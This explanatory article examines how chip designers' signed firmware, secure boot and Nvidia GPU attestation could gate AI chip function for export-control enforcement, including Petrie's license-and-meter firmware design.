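# Attestation as a Condition of Full Chip Function: Control Through the Designer's Firmware, Drivers and Microcode

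## The code a chip designer controls after the sale

Attestation as a condition of full chip function is a proposed way to control AI hardware after it is sold. Companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Intel design the chips that train and run AI models, and they also write the low-level code those chips need to work. Under the proposal, that code would withhold some or all of a chip's functions until the chip produced a signed report on its identity, software or location and someone checked the report. A chip that failed the check might run slowly, be blocked from working with other chips in a cluster, or not run at all.

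The idea comes up mostly in discussions of export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has required licenses for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Legal duties may follow a chip to its later owners, but practical control mostly ends with delivery. A company in a permitted country can lawfully buy a server, then resell or ship it to a buyer the export terms exclude. The trade calls this diversion, and officials have to look for it through paperwork and site visits. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap from the seller's side. Once a GPU (a graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI computation) has shipped, the vendor can no longer see whether the buyer uses it as declared. Even Nvidia's H100, a data-center GPU, keeps no sealed log of its use, and whoever controls the host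 computer can reset or forge its counters.

Monfared and colleagues time how long a GPU takes to solve puzzles, so that their method does not depend on the vendor's firmware, the code that starts and manages the hardware from small controllers inside the chip or on its board. The attestation proposal instead works through that firmware. How much it could control depends on which code the designer actually controls once the chip is in someone else's building.

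### Hashes and signatures

A designer's control over code rests on two pieces of ordinary cryptography. The first is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, 384 bits in the version that Nvidia uses for some of its firmware. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one bit of the file gives an entirely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash as the first. A chip can therefore check whether it has the right 30 megabytes of code by computing their hash and comparing its 48 bytes with the expected value.

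A fingerprint alone does not show who approved the file, since an attacker could send altered code together with the altered code's hash. A digital signature closes that hole. In the RSA scheme, the designer multiplies two secret prime numbers to get a very large number *n*, and picks two matching exponents, *e* and *d*. It publishes *n* and *e* and keeps *d* to itself. To sign a file, it computes the hash, pads it to the length of *n*, and turns the result, *h*, into a signature *s*:

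*s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The chip works out *h* for itself from the file it has received, computes *s*^*e* mod *n*, and lets the file run only if the two numbers agree. They agree because the designer chose the exponents so that the second undoes the first. Anyone can perform the check, but only the holder of *d* can produce a signature that passes. To get *d* from the public numbers an attacker would have to factor *n*, and no publicly known method does that in practice for the 3,072-bit numbers that Nvidia uses.

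An owner cannot change signed firmware and still have the chip accept it, as long as the designer keeps *d* secret and the chip checks the signature correctly. The signature does not hide the code or ensure that it is good, and an owner can still copy the firmware and install it on a thousand chips.

### From power-on to the first computation

Five layers of code run before an H100 does any useful work, and the owner has much more freedom with some layers than with others.

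| Layer | Who writes it | Who signs it | Can the owner replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot code and fuses inside the chip | Nvidia | Nobody: the factory makes it permanent | No |
| Firmware in memory on the board | Nvidia | Nvidia | Only with another version that Nvidia has signed |
| Firmware that the driver loads at each start | Nvidia | Nvidia | Only with another version that Nvidia has signed |
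| Kernel driver on the host computer | Nvidia, with published source code; volunteers have written others | The GPU requires no signature; the host's operating system may | Yes |
| Programming libraries on the host | Nvidia, mostly closed | The GPU requires no signature | In principle, by writing a substitute |

When the GPU powers on, a small controller called the Foundation Security Processor runs code from read-only memory inside the GPU. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the controller runs independently of the host computer and finishes its own start-up before the host's driver loads. The read-only code is the root of trust, on which all later checks rest. Even Nvidia cannot change it in a finished chip, so any mistake in it is permanent. The GPU also contains fuses, tiny elements that an electric current changes once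 and permanently. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), which reconstructs the H100's start-up from patents, a developer forum and intercepted traffic between Nvidia's drivers and the chip, reports that each GPU's fuses hold a unique identity key. Some boards add a separate security chip, made by Microchip, and on those boards both that chip and the GPU's own boot code check the first piece of replaceable firmware.

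That piece comes from flash memory on the board, which also holds the VBIOS, the GPU's counterpart to the start-up code on a PC's motherboard. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS* page, code on the GPU reads this memory to start several controllers before any driver loads. An owner with the right tools can write anything to the flash chip, but the GPU will not run an image that fails its signature check. Official updates also reach owners indirectly. In the Nvidia forum thread *Firmware update on H100 GPU*, users whose firmware was too old for one of Nvidia's guides got a newer version only by asking the company that sold them the hardware.

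The third layer matters most for the proposal. Much of the firmware that manages an H100 comes in the same package as the driver and is loaded from the owner's disk at each start. The driver copies two firmware images into the host's memory and sends the security processor a message with the first image's address and hash, a public key and a signature. The security processor checks the first image and starts it. That image reserves memory on the GPU, copies in the much larger second image, checks it and hands over control. The second image then runs on a controller called the GPU System Processor, or GSP, where it handles initialization and allocates the chip's resources. Gu and colleagues note that bundling this firmware with driver releases makes it easy to update. Nvidia can therefore change how the GPU behaves with an ordinary software release, though the owner decides whether to install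 it.

The designer has less control over the kernel driver, the part of the host's operating system through which programs reach the GPU. In the Nvidia forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, one owner had compiled and loaded a modified driver and was surprised that Nvidia's attestation check still passed. The reply explained that the check covers the firmware that the driver loads, but not the driver itself. The host may also check driver signatures, but on most servers the owner can change the keys for that check or switch it off.

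The libraries sit above the driver, and the main ones belong to CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs. A program requests memory and computation through CUDA, which calls the kernel driver, and the driver passes many of the requests to the firmware on the GSP. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command sent between the driver and that firmware. No signature check on the GPU requires an owner to use CUDA, but writing a replacement for AI work would take a very large amount of labor.

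### Secure boot, revocation and rollback

This chain, in which each stage checks the signature on the next before running it, is called secure boot. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and that the hardware blocks any change to that firmware between loading and the next reset. In the message described above, the public key travels with the image it is used to verify, so an attacker could sign altered code with their own key and send that key along. The check is therefore useful only if the chip can recognize the right key by itself, usually by means of a fingerprint of the accepted key stored in the boot code or the fuses.

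Designers also need a way to withdraw approval, because keys leak and signed code turns out to have security flaws. One way is to revoke the key. A server's motherboard stores a list of certificates, which are signed statements that a given key belongs to a given company. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how the machine halts if the operating system's loader is unsigned or its signature relies on a revoked certificate. A chip can do something similar with fuses that mark a key as invalid. But revoking a key blocks everything it ever signed, including sound versions, and works only on devices that have received the revocation.

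Rollback protection blocks old firmware that has a known flaw but still carries a valid signature. Nvidia's *Ratcheting*, a documentation page for the company's automotive chips, describes how this works. Every firmware file carries a version number inside its signed part, and the chip stores a number in fuses that can rise but never fall. The file may run if its number is equal to or higher than the chip's; otherwise, start-up aborts.

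For Nvidia's own firmware on these chips, the chip's number is the sum of two fuse fields. Nvidia burns one on its production line, and no software can change it afterwards. The other can be raised after the device is deployed, if the equipment maker has opted in by burning another fuse. If the factory field is 3 and the other is 1, the chip's number is 4, and firmware with the number 3, which earlier chips accept, no longer starts. Because a mistake would be permanent, the start-up code burns a fuse only when voltage and temperature are in range. It also raises the number only as far as the older of the device's two stored firmware copies allows, so that the spare copy still works.

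Less is publicly documented about data-center GPUs. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* covers HGX Hopper, the server boards that carry several H100-generation GPUs. For customers who use its Secure AI features on these boards, Nvidia does not support going back from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. This could mean that a fuse blocks the older version, or only that Nvidia will not help customers who install it. The difference would matter a great deal to an attestation scheme, because if nothing blocked the previous release, an owner who disliked a new condition in the firmware could reinstall that release.

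### Two meanings of microcode

Discussions of chip controls also often mention microcode, a word that means different things for central processors and for GPUs. In an Intel or AMD central processor, fixed circuits carry out most simple instructions, while some complicated ones run as a sequence of smaller internal steps, called microcode. The permanent copy is inside the processor, but the manufacturer can issue signed patches. The motherboard's firmware or the operating system loads these into a small on-chip memory at each start, because they are lost when the power goes off. Manufacturers use the patches mainly to fix faults. Gu and colleagues, for example, cite a series of security flaws in the features that AMD and Intel processors use to isolate confidential workloads, and say that these flaws call for prompt firmware and microcode updates.

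On Nvidia's GPUs, "microcode" is a loose name for firmware. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* page calls the code on Nvidia's older controllers, the Falcons, "ucode". This code consists of ordinary programs that run on small embedded processors and play no part in how the GPU's computing units carry out an instruction.

It would also be easier to attach a condition to the normal working of a GPU than a CPU, because the GPU's driver has to load the designer's signed code at every start. An H100 does very little without that firmware, whereas a CPU without its latest patch still starts and runs on the microcode it left the factory with.

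### Signed firmware and the open-source drivers

Linux users of Nvidia cards have seen that a chip designer can withhold functions by requiring signed firmware. Since 2007 a group of developers had been writing Nouveau, an open-source driver, largely by reverse-engineering the cards. In September 2014 Ritger (2014), an Nvidia engineer, told them in *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security* that certain functions of the newest chips would now be open only to firmware that Nvidia had signed. The list was short, but Ritger expected it to grow, and added, "I suspect this will not be the most popular decision".

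The restriction works through privilege levels. On a Falcon controller, code at the highest level can reach almost everything on the chip, and the hardware checks its signature before running it. Code at lower levels, like the driver on the host computer, cannot perform some operations. Nouveau's developers could write their own firmware, but they could not get the chip to run it at the level where it would have been useful.

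Nvidia released its Maxwell generation in two batches, and only the second required signed firmware, which makes for an unusually clean comparison. *Status Report* (Herbst, Pitoiset and colleagues, 2016) gives the dates for Nouveau's support of each. For the February 2014 batch, Nouveau had working graphics acceleration by June 2015, and full manual control of clock speeds was due in November 2016. For the September 2014 batch, the developers waited 17 months for Nvidia to release the signed graphics firmware. They got acceleration working a month later and then stopped, because Nvidia had not released the signed firmware for the power-management controller, which runs the fans. A driver that cannot control the fans cannot safely raise the clock speeds, so the missing firmware limited the speed of the whole card.

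A card starts at the low clock speeds that its VBIOS sets, and the driver is supposed to raise them. Phoronix's *Trying Out Nouveau's Accelerated Pascal Support With DRM-Next, Mesa 17.2-dev* compared drivers in 2017 on the next generation of cards, where Nouveau was stuck at the starting speeds. It found Nvidia's own driver "many times faster", even though the test used only lighter games.

Nouveau regained its speed by giving up direct control of the hardware and relying on more Nvidia firmware. With the Turing generation of 2018, Nvidia added the GSP and began to move work onto it from the driver. It later let Linux distributors ship the GSP's firmware. Corbet (2023) reported in *A Nouveau graphics driver update* that Nouveau could now run supported cards at full speed. But the developers had to build on firmware whose interface changes between releases and is partly undocumented, with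 two files of 20 to 30 megabytes for each device.

Nvidia's open kernel modules, announced in May 2022, follow the same pattern. They are the kernel part of Nvidia's own driver, published as source code under licenses that let an owner read, change and build it. Airlie, a Red Hat engineer who maintains Linux's graphics code, explained in his talk *nouveau* that the release was possible because Nvidia had moved its "secrets" out of the kernel and into the GSP firmware. The modules cannot support cards older than Turing because those cards have no GSP. For Blackwell and later chips they are the only version available, according to Nvidia's driver documentation, and they work with the same closed libraries as the proprietary modules. When a user asked in the forum thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary* whether more would follow, the person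 replying for Nvidia knew of no plans to publish other parts of the driver stack. Nvidia therefore opened a layer that it had not been able to control through signatures, while the signed firmware beneath it took on more of the work.

The episode is good evidence that signed firmware can block particular functions for years while the rest of the chip works. It is weaker evidence that such a block would hold against a determined opponent. Nouveau was a small project (Airlie counted one full-time developer in 2022) with far fewer resources than a government or a company with a warehouse full of idle chips. Owners could also get the withheld speed by installing Nvidia's own driver, regardless of who they were or where the card had ended up.

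### What a start-up check leaves open

Secure boot checks a file's signature against a key. The check runs inside the machine without a network connection, and it gives the same result in a licensed data center as in one that bought its chips from smugglers. The signatures also do not expire. Firmware that Nvidia signed in 2023 will still start an H100 in 2033 if the hardware lasts and nobody has revoked the key or raised the rollback counter. A designer can therefore control which code runs on a chip it sold years ago without being able to control whether the chip keeps working.

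That would take firmware that requires an approval from outside the chip, which has to be renewed, and switches off some function when the approval does not arrive. Secure boot requires no such approval. Monfared and colleagues found no such mechanism in current GPUs, which have no built-in way to limit their rate of work or to account for their use after the sale.

The firmware does seem to control enough of the chip to make full function conditional on attestation. On Turing and later chips, it performs nearly all of the GPU's initialization and power management, as the Nouveau (2023) developers noted when they submitted their support for it to the Linux kernel. Settings stored on the board can also change a great deal without new firmware. The Linux kernel documentation says these settings control, among other things, error correction, the links between GPUs and the confidential-computing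 mode, which shields a customer's data from the operator of the machine. Gu and colleagues measured how the confidential mode changes what the host can read from an H100. They read all of the roughly 4.2 million positions in the address range through which the host controls the GPU. In ordinary mode, 7.94 percent returned a non-zero value. With the confidential mode on, the share fell to 0.02 percent, or 1,042 positions. The mode is meant to protect the customer, but it shows how much of a chip the designer's code can close off to the host machine.

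Nvidia could add such a requirement in a new driver release. On chips not yet made, it could also set the factory fuses so that older firmware never starts. The requirement would be harder to impose on H100s already in use, because their owners would have to install the new release themselves, and the package they already have on disk is validly signed and lacks the requirement.

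## What attestation proves, and to whom

Secure boot runs inside the machine and does not report its result to anyone outside. Attestation gives an outside party a signed report to compare with what it expects. Nvidia has offered this on its data-center GPUs since 2023, mainly for customers who do not want to rely on a cloud company's claims about what is in its servers. A control on AI chips would use the same kind of report, but to check on the chip's owner.

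### The chip, the verifier and the relying party

Intel, whose attestation service also covers Nvidia's GPUs, uses the standard names for the three roles (Intel 2026). The attester is the hardware that produces evidence about itself, along with the software that collects that evidence. The verifier checks the evidence and issues a result, and the relying party decides what to do about it.

Suppose a hospital rents an H100 from a cloud company to run a model on patient records. The GPU is the attester. The verifier may be a program the hospital runs or a service Nvidia runs. The hospital is the relying party, and it sends the records only if the check succeeds. The cloud company holds the hardware but has no say in the decision, because the hospital is protecting itself against the cloud company.

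Under a chip control, the designer or a government agency would be the relying party, and the chip's owner would be in the cloud company's position. The hospital can respond to a failed check by withholding its records. A regulator has no records to withhold, so a failed check would have no consequence for the owner unless the chip itself or the law imposed one.

### Confidential computing

Nvidia built attestation as part of confidential computing, a feature that hides a customer's data and code from the operator of a machine while the machine works on them. Encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to compute on it, and whoever controls the host can then read it. Some Intel and AMD processors can run a confidential virtual machine, a computer simulated in software whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the operator cannot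 get. Nvidia extends this protection to the GPU, which sets aside a region of memory that the host cannot read. Data passes between the virtual machine and the GPU through a shared staging area, where anyone who looks should find only encrypted data.

At start-up, the driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive the keys for this traffic from it. Gu and colleagues list 44 such keys on H100. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a test of the feature on Google's cloud by the security company CENSUS, reports the same number. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, traffic between GPUs is unencrypted on eight-GPU Hopper systems but encrypted on Blackwell.

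The encryption is useless if the device at the other end is really a program imitating a GPU, or a real GPU running old firmware with a known leak. The hospital therefore needs attestation before it sends anything.

Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats the feature covers. Opening a chip's package to probe the wiring would be one example. A cloud company with a reputation to lose is unlikely to try that on its own GPUs, but an owner trying to escape a control might.

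### From the fused secret to a signed report

Attestation starts with the identity key, a secret number that Nvidia burns into the GPU's fuses at the factory. Gu and colleagues infer that only one of the GPU's controllers can read it. The secret key has a public counterpart, as in the signature scheme that protects firmware, and Nvidia signs a certificate that ties this public key to a genuine GPU. Three more certificates link this certificate to Nvidia's root authority.

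The GPU does not sign its reports with the identity key. At each start, it hashes certain pieces of its firmware and mixes the result with the fused secret to make a second key, the attestation key. In outline:

*a* = *F*(*s*, *m*)

The GPU derives its attestation key *a* by using a function *F* to mix the fused secret *s* with the firmware measurements *m*. Changing even one bit of the measured firmware changes *m*, and therefore *a*. The GPU then uses its identity key to sign a certificate for the new public key. If a flaw in one version of this firmware leaks the attestation key, the next version will therefore have a different one.

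To request a report, a verifier sends the GPU a random 32-byte number, called a nonce, which the GPU includes in the report before signing it. Without the nonce, the host could record one good report and keep presenting it after loading different firmware. A nonce has 2^256 possible values, so an old report will practically never contain the one the verifier has just sent.

The report holds 64 records, each with the hash of one measured component, and a block that identifies the driver and VBIOS versions. According to Nvidia's introduction to the service that distributes reference values, the measurements include fixed hardware settings, firmware, the state of the hardware after initialization, some settings that can change during operation, and the code that the driver loads onto the GPU's controllers. They are only a sample of the chip's state, because it would be impractical to hash every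 register and all the memory, or to work out the correct values in advance. Nvidia therefore measures selected registers that matter most for security.

### How the verifier checks the report

The verifier starts with the certificates, two of which come from the GPU and three from the driver. A tampered driver could supply a forged root certificate, so the verifier discards the one it receives and uses its own copy. It checks each signature in the chain and confirms with Nvidia that no certificate has been revoked. It requests the report only after these checks, then checks the report's signature and nonce.

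The verifier also needs to know what the measurements should be. Nvidia produces a signed file of reference measurements with every driver release and another with every VBIOS release. The verifier reads the version numbers in the report, downloads the two matching files, checks their signatures and compares the records one by one. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state. Nvidia has warned in an advisory that a permanent memory repair can make certain Hopper GPUs fail this check, so a mismatch does not always mean tampering. The records have generic names such as "Measurement_1", so an outsider can see that a record matches without knowing which part of the chip it describes.

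Nvidia can use revocation to withdraw its endorsement of a single GPU years after selling it, because a service described in its *API Documentation* gives the current status of device identity certificates. Nvidia can also revoke a driver or VBIOS version, in which case the user should switch to another one, according to its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists the items in an attestation result, includes a warning for certificates on hold, a kind of revocation that the issuer can later lift.

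Certificates can also expire. In a sample result that Intel publishes for Blackwell GPUs, the GPUs' own certificates last until the end of the year 9999, but those for the reference measurements expire in October and December 2027. A GPU with the same driver and VBIOS would fail that part of the check in 2028 unless Nvidia renewed the certificates.

Only the verifier checks whether a GPU's certificate has been revoked, so a GPU with a revoked certificate can keep computing for anyone who does not check.

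### Nvidia's part in every check

Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes three cloud services. One hosts the reference measurements, and another reports whether certificates have been revoked. The third, the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, performs the whole verification and returns a signed result. A customer who does not want to depend on this third service can run Nvidia's open-source verifier inside the virtual machine. But the local verifier still fetches reference measurements and revocation data from Nvidia, so it cannot complete the verification by itself on a network with no outside connection.

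Using another company's service does not remove the dependence on Nvidia. Intel's service verifies the CPU but by default forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia, and if Nvidia's service is down, Intel issues no result at all. Intel also offers a local GPU check, but it still takes its reference data from Nvidia. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product for sites cut off from the internet that keeps copies of the data on the customer's premises, but it is only for customers who have an agreement with Nvidia. Nvidia also announced that from August 15, 2025 all three of its services would require an access key, which a customer gets by opening an account.

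These mostly affect convenience and reliability for the hospital, but they also mean that Nvidia already runs much of what it would need for a chip control. It can identify each chip, define the approved software and withdraw its approval of a particular chip or version.

### What a pass establishes

Passing attestation shows that a device with a key certified by Nvidia has answered a fresh challenge. It also shows that the measured firmware and settings match a release Nvidia has published, and that Nvidia had not revoked the relevant certificates when the verifier checked. The result includes the GPU's model and unique identity number, and shows whether secure boot is on and debugging is off.

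Version 3.0 of *GPU Claims* has 31 items for each GPU. None of them gives the GPU's location, its owner, the purpose of its work or the program it is running. One optional item identifies the GPU's connections to NVSwitches, the chips that link GPUs to one another. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that several of the company's network adapters and switches also support attestation, so a verifier could check more of a cluster than its GPUs.

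The identity number could help establish ownership if Nvidia or a regulator kept a register of buyers. But if a buyer resold a GPU without reporting it, the register would be wrong and the GPU would still pass attestation. Verifying location requires a separate check.

The GPU's report also does not identify the workload. In the Nvidia forum thread *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*, a user asked whether a report could show which program or model had been running. Nvidia's list of measured components suggests that it cannot, since the list covers only the hardware and Nvidia's own code. The CPU can fill part of this gap, because Intel's processors measure the software that a confidential virtual machine starts with. CENSUS prepared a machine from a standard Ubuntu image, calculated some of the expected measurements and matched several exactly. But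 this works only if the relying party knows the image in advance, and even then a standard operating system can load any model after it starts.

Approved code can still have flaws. Gu and colleagues intercepted traffic between an H100 in confidential mode and its driver, and found that the driver encrypted its commands to the firmware but left their headers readable. An attacker on the host could follow the progress of commands, and could try to repeat, reorder or drop some of them by changing the pointers that mark the next command to read or write. Attestation would not detect a weakness like this, because the reference measurements come from the same release as the flawed code.

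A pass can also go out of date. After a reset, the owner can start another version that Nvidia has signed, so a relying party that cares which version is running has to request a new report. The nonce shows that some genuine GPU has just answered, but a dishonest host could pass the challenge on to a GPU in another machine. The hospital is protected because it requests the report through an encrypted session with the GPU that will do its work. A regulator could not rely on that protection, because the owner would control the software that communicates with the GPU in that session.

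### The kernel driver is outside the report

The reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* explains that Nvidia's attestation does not directly check the kernel driver, even though the result includes a driver version. The user who asked concluded that the CPU's attestation would have to cover the driver. CENSUS reaches the same conclusion and warns that a malicious driver could interfere with the encrypted session between the virtual machine and the GPU. The hospital can deal with this because it chooses the software in its virtual machine and can have the CPU measure it.

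An owner subject to a chip control would have no such interest in an honest driver. If the driver blocked work after a failed check, the owner could compile a version without the block, and the GPU's report would look the same. The control would therefore have to enforce its condition in the firmware, which the report does cover, or also require attestation of the host.

### Secure boot, licenses and telemetry

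Discussions of chip controls often mention attestation together with three other mechanisms that do different jobs.

| Mechanism | What it does | Who gets the result | What follows from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Checks the signature on code before the code runs | The chip | The code does not run |
| Attestation | Reports the chip's identity and the code it runs | The verifier and the relying party | Whatever the relying party decides |
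| License | Permits a particular chip to work for a set time or amount of computation | The chip | The chip stops or loses some functions |
| Telemetry | Sends out data on use, health or surroundings | Whoever collects the data | Nothing, unless someone acts on it |

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that after secure boot, the operator is still only assuming that the hardware makers "did the right thing", and that attestation is the extra step that supplies evidence. Attestation itself does not block or permit anything. A designer could require a successful report before issuing a license, but it could also issue licenses on the basis of a payment or a contract, without any attestation.

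In practice, attestation can also give Nvidia some telemetry. The signed report contains neither the GPU's location nor a record of how much it has computed, and confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters because an attacker could use them to work out what a customer is running. But a verifier has to contact Nvidia, which says in a privacy notice that it collects the IP addresses and unique GPU identities that come with such requests. An IP address indicates location only roughly and is easy to disguise. Still, if every GPU had to attest regularly, Nvidia would build a record of which chips were in service and where their requests seemed to come from.

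### How far the vendors have to be trusted

CENSUS ran its test in April 2025 on a Google server with Intel CPUs and an H100. The main attestation steps worked as expected, and its criticism mostly concerns the CPU side. Google supplies a signed copy of the firmware that starts the virtual machine, but not its source code, so customers can confirm that the right file is running but can't check what it does. Intel can obtain the private key that certifies a processor's attestation key, so it could sign false evidence that would pass every check. CENSUS calls this unlikely, but customers still have to trust Intel not to do it.

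Gu and colleagues describe the GPU side as a proprietary system that outsiders can hardly inspect. They could not tell for certain which of the GPU's controllers produces the attestation report, because Nvidia named one in a talk and another in its patents. They consider this uncertainty harmless, since both controllers are inside the trusted part of the chip. They were more concerned about the few control positions that the host can still read in confidential mode, and called on Nvidia to explain what those positions are for.

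Neither team found that a vendor had abused its position. But Nvidia signs the identity certificates, the firmware and the reference measurements, so it could certify a key that is not in any GPU, or approve firmware with an undisclosed function, and the check would still pass. A draft at the IETF, an internet standards body, defines a common format for combined CPU and GPU results, which would make them easier for other parties to use, but Nvidia would still be the one vouching for the GPU.

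A hospital that uses Nvidia hardware already trusts Nvidia this far. A regulator that wants to check Nvidia itself, or a foreign owner who suspects the firmware serves the US government, would need evidence from someone else.

### The ready state

Even after passing attestation, a GPU in confidential mode runs no CUDA programs until someone sets its "ready state" to 1. According to Nvidia's guide to its attestation software, this does not happen automatically. The user, or the system that manages the user's machines, checks the attestation result and then gives the command. Google Cloud tells customers to set the state after every reboot. If someone sets it back to 0 after attestation, the driver fails to load and the only remedy is to reset the entire virtual machine, according to Nvidia's operations guide.

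Nvidia calls attestation the "gatekeeper" to confidential computing, and its ready state resembles the proposed attestation gate, since a working GPU sits idle until someone approves it. But the ready state serves the user, who decides whether to give that approval. The approval command in Nvidia's and Google's instructions consists of a setting and the number 1. It includes no proof that attestation succeeded, so a user could apparently run it without doing the check. CENSUS found that the ready state blocked work as intended, but that it had no technical definition and did not appear in the attestation report. These gaps matter little to the hospital, which has no reason to approve a GPU it hasn't checked.

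The ready state also exists only in confidential mode, which an administrator can switch off with a setting on the board that takes effect at the next reset. The GPU then runs CUDA programs without anyone's approval. Nvidia's software can still collect and verify an attestation report from a supported GPU when confidential mode is off.

The proposal would give the decision to the designer or a regulator. For that to work against an unwilling owner, the GPU's firmware would have to require, in ordinary mode as well, a signed approval that the owner could not produce.

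## How a successful check could be made a condition of operation

Most proposals supply this approval as a license that runs out after a set time or amount of computation. With attestation added, the whole loop runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns a signed report on its identity and firmware.
2. The verifier compares the report with the reference measurements. It may also look up things the report cannot contain, such as whether the registered owner may still have the chip.
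3. If everything is in order, the licensing authority signs a license for that chip.
4. Software on the owner's computer passes the license to the chip. The firmware checks the signature and switches on the functions it was withholding.
5. A meter on the chip counts down as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the firmware withholds the functions again until a new license arrives.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that an authority can revoke a time-limited license by declining to issue the next one. The authority therefore doesn't have to send the chip a shutdown order, which matters for diverted chips because their owners are unlikely to leave them connected so they can receive one.

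O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, divide any licensing scheme into licenses, meters and "throttling actions", which are the restrictions on a chip that has no license. Attestation is not one of these parts, so a licensing scheme makes operation depend on attestation only if the authority requires a satisfactory attestation report before signing a license.

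The authority could also require evidence of what the chip has computed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests renewing a license only if, for example, a snapshot of the chip's memory matches the owner's declared record of its work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), chips send out certificates describing what they have computed and lose some functions if no confirmation comes back in the expected time, so the confirmation acts as a license. The firmware could be much the same in each case, since it only has to check for a valid signature.

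### Petrie's firmware design

Two reports from January 2024, one by the research organization RAND, outlined licenses of this kind. Later that year, Petrie (2024) worked out the first detailed version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. He kept it as simple as possible so that a chip company could deliver it within a year, ideally as a firmware update to chips it had already sold.

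Petrie's license is a small file with three entries: the ID of the chip it is for, the number of clock cycles the chip may run, and a license number. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that synchronizes a chip's circuits, and his example license allows 10^15 cycles. The regulator signs the file with its private key. The matching public key is part of the firmware, so an owner who swapped in a different key would invalidate the designer's signature on the firmware, and the chip would not start.

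Once secure boot has finished, the firmware looks in the chip's storage for a license that passes four tests:

- The ID in the license is the chip's own.
- The license number is higher than that of any license the chip has already used.
- The allowance is a reasonable number (not negative, for instance).
- The signature fits the contents of the license and the regulator's public key.

The signature test stops owners from writing their own licenses. The ID test stops them from using one license on multiple chips, and the number test stops them from reusing a license on the same chip.

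As a logical condition, the firmware accepts a license *L* if and only if

[ID(*L*) = *d*] AND [number(*L*) > *u*] AND [0 < cycles(*L*) ≤ *c*] AND [signature(*L*) is valid under *K*]

where *d* is the chip's ID, *u* is the highest license number it has used, and *K* is the regulator's public key. The ceiling *c* is one way to make "reasonable" precise, since Petrie gives no figure. On accepting a license, the firmware sets *u* to the new license's number and then adds the license's cycles to the remaining allowance, *A*. The chip computes if and only if *A* > 0.

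The firmware has to update *u* before it adds the cycles. Otherwise, an owner who cut the power between the two steps might be able to reuse the license.

Attestation does not appear in the firmware's condition. It belongs to the regulator's half of the gate:

sign *L* only if [the chip's report is good] AND [the owner is approved]

Together, the two conditions mean that a working chip is one whose report satisfied the regulator at some point before its current allowance began.

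As the chip runs, the firmware subtracts the cycles used from the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another license. If it has none, it sends an error message requesting more and does no computation until a valid one arrives, which engineers call failing closed. Petrie suggests letting a chip store several licenses so that an approved owner's work isn't interrupted each time one runs out.

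Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track time in use. He wanted to switch whole chips on or off without judging what they were doing. O'Gara and colleagues list more selective meters. For example, counting the data that passes between chips would mainly limit work spread over many chips, while counting energy would limit heavy use of any kind. Several meters together would also be harder to cheat, because the firmware could compare their readings.

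One weakness is that an ordinary user's chip loses whatever remains of its current license when it loses power. To prevent this, the chip would need permanent memory that its firmware can rewrite but its owner can't, and Petrie does not assume that existing chips have any.

### What the regulator needs from the report

Rollback protection keeps an owner from going back to a release without the licensing code, but only if someone has raised the chip's minimum version. A report on the firmware now running does not show whether anyone has raised it. Petrie therefore wants the report to include the minimum version. He did not know whether current reports contain it, and proposed adding it if they don't.

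The other problem is that Petrie's license carries no date, so an owner who expects to be cut off could stockpile licenses and use them for years. Petrie suggests that regulators issue more licenses only after receiving attested evidence that the chip has used its earlier ones. If the attestation report includes *u*, the regulator can subtract *u* from the number of the last license it issued to find how many unused licenses the owner has.

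With these two additions, a report would cover the chip's past license use and the firmware it can still run, as well as the firmware it is running now. Petrie rates the additions as medium in importance, below secure boot and rollback protection, because the basic lock works without them.

### Where the check runs

A check in the driver would be the easiest to write but also the easiest to remove, and attesting the host computer would only partly help. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that a processor can supply evidence of which software ran, but this doesn't stop the owner from running other software without the check. The driver would still be useful for carrying reports and licenses between the chip and the outside world. It wouldn't need to be trusted for this, because it can't forge either one.

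Firmware is the obvious place for the gate on current GPUs. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU has 10 to 40 small processor cores based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor design. Some of these cores make up the GSP, which can reach everything in the GPU, including its memory controllers. The hardware needed to run a check and act on the result is therefore already in place, but only Nvidia can sign the code. Other parts of a server, such as network cards and the module that manages the server, also have processors that their makers could reprogram. A gate in one of these parts might not need Nvidia's cooperation, but an owner could replace the part more easily than the GPU.

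Petrie warns that owners may find ways of using a chip that avoid the comparison between meter and allowance, and recommends tying the comparison to operations that happen often and are hard to disable. The GSP's allocation of memory could be one trigger, but the firmware would probably need a regular timer as well, because a program that has all the memory it needs could run for weeks without requesting more.

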